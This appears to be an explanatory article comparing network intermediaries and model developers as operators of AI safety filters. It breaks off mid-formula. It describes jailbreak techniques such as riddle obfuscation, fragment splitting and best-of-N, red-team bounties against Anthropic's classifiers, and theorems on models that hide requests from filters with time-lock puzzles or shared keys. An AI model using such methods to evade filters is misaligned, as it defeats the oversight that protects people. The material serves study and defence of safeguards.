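# Should AI safety filters be run by network intermediaries or by model developers?

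## Who can read and filter traffic between a user and a model

A safety filter is software that checks what people ask an AI model, or what the model answers, and can block either. It is separate from the model, so it can run on another company's computers. Developers, the companies that train models, often run their own filters. But a prompt and its answer usually pass through several other companies' systems, and any company that can read the text could filter it too. People disagree about which companies should do the filtering. A filter in the right place might stop someone from getting help with a chemical weapon, but the same software could also block lawful speech for millions of people.

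Much of the disagreement turns on what each company can see.

### The path of one prompt

A student opens a chemistry-tutoring app on her phone and asks why mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous. A small business built the app, but another company trained the large language model that generates the answers.

Her mobile provider, the carrier, sends the question over the internet to a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand in front of the business's website to speed it up and protect it from attack. The CDN passes the question to the business's own server, which adds instructions about how a tutor should behave and sends everything on towards the model. The business may route all its model traffic through a gateway, a proxy it has chosen. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes one such product, which can check prompts before they reach the model and replies before they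 reach the user. The business may also buy its access from an API broker (or router), which resells many developers' models through one interface. The question finally reaches the host, the company whose computers run the model. The reply travels back through the same companies in reverse order.

Few prompts pass through all of these. A prompt typed into a developer's own chatbot skips the gateway and the broker, but other companies may still handle it. OpenAI's list of sub-processors, last updated in July 2026, names Cloudflare as the CDN for its API and its ChatGPT business plans, and six companies (Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras) as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. A person can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and run it at home. That person is then the host, and the prompt never crosses a network.

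### Where encryption begins and ends

Nearly all this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the standard encryption between two endpoints. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes the steps. The two computers agree on a version and a set of ciphers, and the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. They then establish a shared secret key and use it to encrypt everything that follows. This protects only one connection, so if a message travels over four connections, the company at each point where two connections meet decrypts it and encrypts it again.

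The carrier is not at a join. It has no key, and it sees only the addresses involved, usually the name of the server, and the timing and size of the packets. Size gives away more than one might expect, because TLS barely changes it. In McDonald and Bar Or's notation,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Chatbots send a reply in pieces as the model writes it, so an observer on the line collects a long series of sizes and intervals. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, gathered such series from 28 commercial models. They used 100 rewordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to spot the money laundering. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out such conversations without a false alarm even if only one in 10,000 was on the topic, while catching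 5 to 20% of them.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of ten models was in use 97.7% of the time. It sorted prompts into six broad categories, such as code generation and logical reasoning, with 76.7% accuracy. The test was fairly easy because it used only 60 different prompts and the classifier had seen labelled examples of every category.

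These numbers are worrying for someone living under a hostile government, but they don't give a carrier much of a filter. A classifier that catches only 5 to 20% of the conversations it targets misses most of them, and knowing that a prompt concerns "code generation" is no reason to block it. The classifier also relies on patterns in the reply, so much of the answer may have reached the user before the carrier can guess its topic. To filter on content, a carrier would have to decrypt the conversation, which employers and governments have sometimes arranged for other kinds of traffic.

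A content delivery network (CDN) can already read the traffic it carries between a visitor and a website, because the visitor's encrypted connection ends at the CDN. Cloudflare's *Encryption modes* describes two separate connections, one from the visitor to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the website's own server. For this to work, the website either shares its private key with the CDN or lets the CDN obtain certificates in its name. According to *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020), CDNs change the notion of the "end" in end-to-end encryption.

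Websites have every reason to protect passwords, yet many let their content delivery network (CDN) read them. *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) found that, among the 50,000 most popular websites, 33% of those with a CDN and a login let the CDN receive passwords in plain text. A site that exposes passwords this way probably also exposes the questions its users send to a model. CDNs also examine what they receive. Radwan and Zejnilovic report in *Password reuse is rampant* that 41% of successful logins on sites behind Cloudflare in the autumn of 2024 used passwords that had already leaked. Cloudflare could only calculate this by checking logins across many customers' sites.

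Brokers have the same kind of access. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a broker ends the customer's TLS session and opens a second one to the model's provider. This lets it read and alter the prompt, the reply, any passwords or keys in the traffic, and any commands the model has issued for the customer's computer to run. A broker can therefore block dangerous answers, but it can also tamper with harmless ones, and the customer cannot tell from outside whether a reply is the one the model gave.

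Whether a broker between a user and a model can read their traffic depends on how it is designed. Xie and colleagues built one in which only a small sealed component, running in a protected region of the processor, handles readable text. The company operating it sees little beyond message lengths, timing and usage counts, and the design adds a delay of about six milliseconds per request. Customers would gain a good deal of privacy, but the operator would lose the ability to filter unless it put the filter inside the sealed component and customers accepted it there.

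### Developer and host

Developers often run their own models, but not always. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, those companies cannot access the accounts where their models run, so they may never see a user's question.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic before they could use the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and replies for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, to allow checks for patterns of misuse. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that neutrality had been the whole point of Bedrock. AWS later changed its terms,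 and under its current *Data retention*, AWS stores the traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff carry out any human review, and Anthropic does not receive the content.

So the developer wrote the rule and the host enforces it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that its real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic, even from customers it has exempted from storage. The developer and the host therefore divide the work of filtering Fable 5 on Bedrock.

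### What each party can see

The table shows the usual position. Individual contracts and products can change it.

| Party | Read the prompt? | Read the reply? | See the whole conversation? | See the model's internal computations? | Identify the end user? | See many users at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | No | No | No | No | Yes, as a subscriber | Yes, but only addresses, timing and sizes |
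| CDN | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, by joining up separate messages | No | Often, from network address or login | Yes, across many websites |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Only if the app passes on an identifier | Yes, for the businesses that use it |
| API broker | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Knows its customer, seldom the person behind the customer | Yes, across many developers' models |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Knows its customer, seldom the person behind the customer | Yes, for the models it runs |
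| Developer | If it is the host, or the host shares | If it is the host, or the host shares | If it is the host, or the host shares | If it is the host | In its own apps | If it is the host, or the host shares |

"Usually" appears in the fourth column because most chat applications resend the earlier turns with each new message, since the model keeps no memory between requests. Anyone who can read the latest request can therefore read the conversation so far. But the CDN in front of the student's app may receive only her newest message, because the business's server adds the earlier turns afterwards.

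The fifth column matters because only the host can run an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal computations as the model generates text.

The last column matters because some misuse doesn't show in a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same point about people who coordinate across accounts. It previews a system in which software looks for patterns in stored conversations and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Brokers make such patterns harder for the host to detect. Xie and colleagues describe a broker as forwarding each request under an account from a pool it manages, so the host sees the broker's account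 instead of the attacker's. The broker could still detect the pattern if it looked for it.

A developer that hosts its own model and runs its own app has the fullest view of any party, with a yes in every column. But it sees only the traffic to its own models, so if someone splits a project between three developers' chatbots, each developer sees only part of it.

### Refusals, filters and mistakes

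The simplest safeguard is a trained refusal, which involves no filter. A well-known chatbot asked for a nerve agent recipe will normally decline because its developer trained it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety plan that lists such training separately from "input and output filters". Because a trained refusal is part of the model, no intermediary can supply it.

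An input filter checks the prompt. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao shows a user asking an OpenAI model how to steal company data without being detected. Cloudflare's gateway classifies the prompt as non-violent crime and returns an error message without forwarding the prompt to OpenAI. An output filter checks the reply. If a user asks for a short story about a chemist and the model includes a working explosive recipe to make it realistic, only an output filter would stop the recipe, because nothing in the prompt was objectionable.

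A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid. The model solves the riddle and explains how to make the substance in the same flowery language, so an output filter that reads only the reply misses the instructions. In the paper, Anthropic addresses this with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. Any party in the table that can read both could run one.

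Overblocking is the opposite failure, in which a filter blocks harmless material. A filter that reacted to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" would keep the student from learning about a household danger she ought to know about. McDonald and Bar Or encountered something similar by accident when providers' content filters blocked some of the unrelated questions they had drawn at random from the question-and-answer site Quora. Overblocking can be rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's filter refused 0.38% of real traffic, and that a later version, running in the background without blocking anyone, flagged 0.05%. Some of those exchanges were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless ones was lower.

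### Who must, who may, and who answers

Filters can run in more than one place. The student's question could pass through a gateway's input filter, then the developer's, then the safeguards trained into the model, and the reply could face as many checks on the way back. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends input and output filters as one component among several, because obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often defeat a check on text.

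Stacking filters blocks more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 0.5% of them, and their errors are unrelated, about 1.5% fail. The added protection is harder to estimate, because a disguised harmful request that gets past one filter may well get past the next.

The dispute is over whether the law should require anyone to run a filter, and if so whom; whether a CDN or carrier may add one that neither the user nor the developer asked for; and who is responsible when a filter fails. Current terms leave the last question fairly open. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the business that built the app is responsible for whatever its users type, but AWS can suspend that business's access, and Anthropic, as the developer, sets conditions for its own models.

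Two of the four criteria for comparing the candidates are jailbreak resistance and reliability. Jailbreak resistance is how much skill and time a determined person needs to get dangerous answers past the filter. Reliability is whether, in ordinary use, the filter is switched on, catches plainly harmful requests, leaves harmless ones alone and keeps working when traffic is heavy.

Accountability means that a person whose request fails can find out which company blocked it and why, and can get the decision reversed. It also means that someone bears the consequences when a filter lets something dangerous through. With five or six companies on the path, users may not be able to tell from an error message whose filter produced it.

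Censorship risk is the danger that a company or a government will widen a filter built to block content about nerve agents so that it also covers lawful speech. The risk grows with the number of people behind the filter and with how hard it is for them to switch providers. A business can switch to another gateway, but a person whose only available carrier starts filtering cannot switch. A CDN that serves many websites could apply a new rule to all of them in an afternoon.

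## Theoretical arguments about where filters can work

The engineers who built early computer networks faced a similar choice about more ordinary functions, such as whether the network or the computers at each end should check that a file has arrived undamaged. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions need knowledge that only the applications at the two ends have. A network can't perform such a function completely, though a partial version may improve performance.

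### The end-to-end argument

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a file moving from computer A to computer B. A's disk may misread the file, software on either machine may miscopy it, the network may lose or change some of the data, or one computer may crash halfway through. Even if the network's operators eliminated every network error, the other faults could still damage the file, so a careful application has to check it anyway, using a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Once the file is on B's disk, B reads it back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A, which compares it with the original and repeats the transfer if the two differ. This check gets the file across correctly whether or not the network is especially reliable.

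Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the network to catch errors. The network checked data as it travelled between relay computers, but not while a relay held it in memory. One relay developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted some of the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

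Partial checks can still be useful. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages arrives whole less than 1% of the time, so it makes sense for the network to resend lost messages. But every application then bears the overhead of resending, including those that don't need it, and the network may resend less efficiently because it has less information than the applications do.

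### Who is at the ends of a conversation with a model

The sender and recipient of a file both want it to arrive intact. In a conversation with a model, the two ends are the user and the model, but a user who asks for a nerve agent recipe wants the filter to miss the request. The filter therefore has to run at the model's end or somewhere in between.

A good check depends on how the particular model will respond. The riddle that disguises hydrochloric acid as "winter's breath" may be dangerous, but only if the model can solve it. The host can run the model and check the answer. A gateway's input filter has to predict the answer, and a broker's has to do so for every model the broker sells. The end-to-end argument therefore implies that the host needs a filter whatever the intermediaries do. An intermediary's filter could still be useful as a lightweight first pass that rejects crude requests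 before they use expensive computing time. But the filter's delays and overblocking would affect all of the intermediary's customers, including a toxicologist with good reason to ask about poisons.

A business that knows its gateway has a filter may also repeat MIT's mistake and decide not to pay for a second filter, without finding out what the first one misses.

The same paper contains the beginnings of an argument for intermediaries. Saltzer and colleagues want applications to encrypt their own data, because encryption by the network leaves the data readable at each end. But they add that an organisation might also have its network encrypt everything automatically, in case a misbehaving user or program sends out something it shouldn't. Policing users and programs in this way is a different job from serving them. An employer does much the same when it filters prompts at its gateway to stop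 staff from pasting trade secrets into a chatbot. A government that doesn't trust developers to filter their own models could use this reasoning too. The end-to-end argument provides little basis for objecting, except that the intermediary's filter will be incomplete.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* calls its argument a guideline and shows how it changes with the application. In a phone call, playing damaged speech is better than waiting for a clean copy, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. With a recorded message, a short delay does no harm and accuracy matters more. Filters involve a similar tradeoff. A person chatting with a model notices a pause of several seconds, but someone who leaves an AI agent working overnight won't mind a slow and thorough check. This flexibility has made the argument popular with people who disagree with each other. Mittal, in *End-to-End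 Arguments and Design Philosophy*, a set of lecture slides, calls the paper the internet's "Sacred Text" and notes that everyone cites it to support their own position.

### Harm depends on context

Even the host may not know enough to tell whether a text is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this usually depends on what someone does with the text, which the model can't find out. In phishing, for example, a criminal emails the victim a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention a project deadline and ask the recipient to open a document, as many honest emails do. Only the document is malicious, and the criminal never has to show it to the model. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to help with phishing unless it refuses to write emails at all.

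They make the same point about biological weapons. Someone making one must obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the result. Most of the questions this raises are about general biology, so the only way to ensure that a model never helps is to have it refuse all bioengineering questions. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

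Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented.

The essay is about models, but a filter that reads the same text lacks the same context. Some companies on the path have more context than others. The business that built the chemistry-tutoring app knows that its users are students, so a detailed question about making a toxic gas in bulk is out of place there. A pharmaceutical company knows that its users are chemists. Either company can adjust the filter in its gateway accordingly, though the gateway's operator knows only what the company tells it.

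The host has the history of each account. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier to judge than a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst can wait for further evidence, such as the model's text appearing in a disinformation campaign. They suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument supports reviewing accounts after the fact more than it supports filters that must decide within moments. Where customers come through a broker, it also supports having the broker review accounts.

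Organisations outside the network path hold much of the missing context. An email provider can examine the link in a phishing email, and a laboratory supplier knows who ordered what. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be in places like these, and point out that email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have been improving for a couple of decades.

The essay's argument applies better to some kinds of harm than to others. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for complete instructions to make a nerve agent, so a filter can assess a request for them with little information about the person asking. The essay also dates from March 2024. As people give models longer projects, a conversation may reveal more of its purpose than a few isolated questions did then. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees with many of the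 essay's points but objects to ruling out any level of intervention in advance. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it.

Safety engineers in other industries assess a system for the context in which it will be used, such as a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Work on the most capable AI models is mostly "upstream", such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, whatever application it ends up in. A filter that a developer applies to all of its customers is upstream, and has to suit both a tutoring app and a pharmaceutical company. A gateway's filter can be downstream, because it can be set for a particular application. That should help it avoid overblocking,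 but it doesn't make the filter better at spotting disguised requests.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no fast input filter can work against disguised requests. The proof depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

The argument begins with a powerful model, M, that gives harmful answers to at least some prompts. An input filter checks prompts before they reach M. The filter's designers may train it on real data and send M as many test prompts as they like, but in use the filter can't read M's parameters and must run much faster than M.

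There is also an "innocent prompt generator", G, a program that writes the sort of prompts honest users send. The filter must accept nearly everything G produces; otherwise, a filter that blocked every prompt would count as a success. G must also have high entropy, meaning its prompts vary widely and nobody can predict the next one.

Theorem 1 can then be stated informally. For any such G, there exist an adversarial prompt generator G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ such that:

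- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful outputs; and
- if time-lock puzzles exist, no input filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the team's later conference version, explains that M′ answers a disguised harmful request almost exactly as M would answer the undisguised one. M′ and M behave identically on nearly all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the difference. If the filter blocks the prompts of G′, it must block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

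### How a puzzle can hide a prompt

A time-lock puzzle is a message that nobody can read until they have done a set amount of computing. The best-known kind, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, uses repeated squaring. Its maker chooses two prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, picks a starting number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To find it, a solver squares r, takes the remainder, squares the result, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

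The maker has a shortcut because anyone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and a solver has to square ten times to get 16. The maker divides 2^10, which is 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, so the solver can't work out p and q, and the maker can choose t to be as large as they like.

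Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt. A language model usually has several suitable next words and picks among them at random. In the proof, G′ makes these choices using a puzzle and an encrypted request that the puzzle's solution unlocks. Both look like random numbers, so the finished prompt reads like any other prompt from G. The model M′ has extra machinery that recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the request.

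A filter that can't perform t squarings can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If it could, it could also distinguish a puzzle from random numbers without doing the squarings, which the security of the puzzle rules out. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, but decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle, though other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from a problem that may withstand one.

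Ball and colleagues also consider models that cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key for the attacker to use. The result then requires no time-lock puzzles and covers every polynomial-time filter, the usual definition of "efficient" in computer science. This is less surprising, because two parties who share a secret can hide messages from a third. It could still matter if someone altered an open-weight model to cooperate in this way and ran it on a rented server, because an intermediary that read all the traffic might not detect the hidden messages.

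### Filters that read the reply or rewrite the prompt

Theorem 1 concerns input filters. In its proof, M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, as M would, so an output filter might well catch the reply.

Ball and colleagues address this in Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the conference version). Their output filter reads the prompt and the reply together, as an exchange classifier does, and may run longer than the model, but only in polynomial time. They measure harm with a function H that scores each reply by its eventual effect in the world, where zero is harmless. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H. The theorem states that for every model M there are a model M′, about as fast as M, and a measure of harm H′ such that the outputs of M′ are harmful under H′, but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. The proof uses a puzzle hidden in the reply this time, which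 is far too hard for either the model or the filter to solve.

The result about output filters sounds more damaging than the one about input filters, but it depends on the harm being hard to recognise. The paper notes that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Its example of the difficult kind is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain groups of clients. A working recipe for a nerve agent is much easier to recognise, at least in readable form. A reply could contain the recipe in a scrambled form that takes too long for a filter to decode, since a filter may have only a second or so and a user may have a week. That again requires a model that someone has built or persuaded to scramble its answers, and a filter could treat an unexplained block of scrambled text as suspicious. The hidden messages in the theorem look like ordinary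 prose, however, so a filter could not spot them this way.

Some gateways edit prompts instead of blocking them, for example by removing personal details. Ball and colleagues extend their argument to these gateways using watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that let a developer prove that its model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden request. An intermediary that lightly paraphrased every prompt would therefore have no guarantee of destroying hidden requests. Heavier editing might destroy them, but it would also change what honest users had asked.

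### How far the theorems reach

According to Marinov and Fitzgerald's *Lecture 18* (2026), the theorem on input filters shows that for any honest model there is a malicious replacement, newly built around it, that a filter can't protect. It does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks. A developer that trained its model honestly has not built that replacement. The proof is therefore narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that there will apparently always be a way through whatever walls anyone builds. *Lecture 18* is a write-up of an April 2026 lecture at MIT by Gluch, a co-author of the proof, and the lecture is the nearest thing to a published reply.

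Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but respond that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical oddity. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish how likely contrived weaknesses in AI filters are to become real. Attackers have used disguised text that real models can decode and small filters cannot, so the general worry about weak filters isn't hypothetical. The evidence for that worry comes from tests, and the theorem adds little to it.

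Their other defence of the construction matters more for the choice between developers and intermediaries. In the conference version, they point out that an outside body may impose a filter without access to the model's internals. Such a filter should work for all models, so one model that defeats it is enough to show that no universal guarantee exists. A CDN or a broker is in much the same position, since it would apply one filter to traffic for many models it did not build and can't inspect. A developer needs its filter to work only for its own models, and could try to make sure that none of them has learned to read messages the filter can't.

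The result also applies only when the filter is much weaker than the model. If the model takes about t steps to produce each token (a word or part of a word), the formal theorem rules out filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, for example, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters that take fewer than a million. Commercial filters are weaker than the models they guard, but perhaps by a much smaller margin. Ball and colleagues mention Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and is significantly smaller than models such as GPT-5. A filter with a hundredth of the model's parameters isn't a million times faster, and because the theorem gives no value for ε, it doesn't establish whether such a filter is weak enough to fail.

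The theorem on input filters also does not rule out a filter as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald report that this case is left aside because an equally capable filter could be used in place of the untrusted model, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues make the same objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals of its own.

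The objection is reasonable if the concern is a malicious model. It is weaker if the concern is a malicious user, because a host that trusts its model can run a second copy as the judge, though this might roughly double the cost of each request. A broker could similarly ask another developer's best model to judge each prompt, so developers don't necessarily have stronger filters than intermediaries. A CDN would find this harder because its business depends on responding quickly.

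### Inside and outside the model

Both main theorems are about filters outside the model, whoever runs them. A developer that puts a small separate classifier in front of its own model differs from a gateway that does so only in knowing the model better. The theorems therefore support filtering by whoever can look inside the model as it runs, which in practice means the host, but they don't directly support choosing developers over intermediaries.

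Access to a model's activations could help a filter because, in the proof, M′ processes the hidden request just as M would once it has unlocked it. An activation probe that had learned to recognise M's internal computations on harmful requests might recognise them in M′ after that point, even though the prompt looked innocent. Nobody has proved that probes would succeed in general, and a model built to deceive might also disguise its computations.

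*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes a related case for reading the model's internal states. It describes separate filters as the best option for anyone without access to the model, but says they cannot detect what happens inside it. It also argues that an external filter checks a reply only after the attack has succeeded. That is true if the attack has taken control of the model, but if the danger is that a user will read a dangerous recipe, blocking the reply before it leaves the host is soon enough.

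Contracts and law determine who has access to a model's internals, so that can change. On Bedrock, for example, AWS could in principle run probes, but the developer could not. Ball and colleagues conclude that a government body that audits models should have access to their parameters. An outside checker with that access could judge a model by more than its prompts and replies.

### Later results

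Two works from November 2026 examine whether a perfect filter can exist, even with unlimited time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws on Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computing. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, such as eventually deleting a file, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter that must judge programs written by a model therefore can't always be right. The paper separates this from the question Ball and colleagues study, whether a filter that could exist would take too long to run.

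*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that run programs. It calls a guardrail "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. When danger depends on what a program does, no guardrail can be both. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because infinitely many programs do the same dangerous thing.

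These results apply equally to a developer, a gateway and a carrier, and they don't rule out filters that make few mistakes. A guardrail could be sound if it blocked every program it couldn't verify as safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that such caution can be unsafe if it blocks things people need for their safety, such as the answer to the student's question about bleach and ammonia. The results matter more for agents that write code than for chatbots, because deciding whether a page of text contains a recipe doesn't involve predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

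Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study the risk of harmful replies that remains when a developer combines trained refusals with a limited filter. Training makes a harmful reply less likely but rarely impossible. It might cut a reply's chance from 20% to 0.01%. The filter can query the model at most q times for each prompt, for example by generating 16 replies and choosing the one that looks safest. The paper's main proposition is that, for any fixed q, the chance of a harmful reply can't fall below some positive number, which the authors call a harm floor.

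The proposition can't be quite right as worded, because a filter that refused every request would let no harm through. It must assume that the filter has to deliver one of the model's replies. The supporting theorems come with only proof sketches. According to one, the harm that a certain class of filters lets through is at least a constant times d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful replies is and m is the number of queries. That bound halves whenever the number of queries doubles, so by itself it gives no reason to expect the harm to level off.

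The benefit of trying more replies did level off in experiments by Dutt and colleagues, who sent adversarial prompts to several models through filters with different query limits. With a simple filter and a small model, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion parameters), it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. But both the filters and the test for harmful replies relied mostly on keyword rules, and the filters had to select a reply even when every candidate was bad, whereas a commercial filter can block them all. The results suggest that trying more replies brings diminishing returns for filters of this type, but they are poor evidence of a limit on better ones.

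Dutt and colleagues' "white-box" filter did slightly worse than the simple filter at every number of queries they list. But it only added rough scores for a reply's length and confidence, and did not read the model's internal computations as an activation probe would, so the result doesn't show whether access to those computations helps.

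## Red-team tests of a developer's own filters

Some of the best evidence on whether access to a model's internals improves a filter comes from Anthropic. It has paid outsiders to red-team several versions of its own filters, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before malicious users do. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, because someone building a weapon needs answers to many questions.

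### The first generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the filter should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without trained refusals then wrote both allowed and prohibited prompts and replies, and the team translated and reworded them and added known jailbreaks. They used the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

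The team tested two versions in different ways. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical for Anthropic to release.

The better-known figures come from a later, cheaper version aimed at chemical weapons, which Anthropic tested with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. With only Claude's trained refusals in place, 86% of the prompts succeeded. With the classifiers added, 4.4% did. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but that is a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too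 few to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. It withstood 339 participants for five days. Over the next two days, four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. Blocking 95% of automated attacks therefore did not ensure that the filter would withstand determined people for a week.

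One apparently successful attack on the earlier prototype was due to a software fault. The classifier correctly flagged the reply, but the system kept sending it for up to 128 more tokens. A gateway or broker that filtered replies as they arrived would also have to stop each reply once it was flagged, on connections to many different models.

### Reading the prompt and reply together

Cunningham and colleagues later attacked an updated version of the two-classifier system and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking fragments and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its reply, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid. Such tricks often make the model less capable, though a better attack might weaken it less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one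 attack and to 32% under another.

To address both weaknesses, the team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt and the partial reply together every few tokens. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model processed the replies.

To compare the systems, the team gave red-teamers eight target questions and offered up to $35,000 for a strategy that worked on all of them. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of the details that an unrestricted model's answers usually contain. A reply passed if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced passing replies to more than five of the eight questions.

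This grading can overstate an attacker's success. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring participants had either reworded the question until it was nearly harmless or elicited very long answers that happened to mention items on the checklist.

Because the exchange classifier was expensive to run, the team tried a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can flag exchanges more readily, since a false alarm only leads to a second check. It passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost less than a fifth as much to run as the exchange classifier.

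No one in the bounty programme found a single attack on the cascade that produced answers to all eight questions as full as an unrestricted model's. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore reflect what paid volunteers found in several hundred thousand attempts, and a well-equipped team could do better.

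### The probe and the ensemble

While a model writes, it produces a long list of numbers at every token, called activations, which its host normally throws away. The final system puts them to use with an activation probe. At token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

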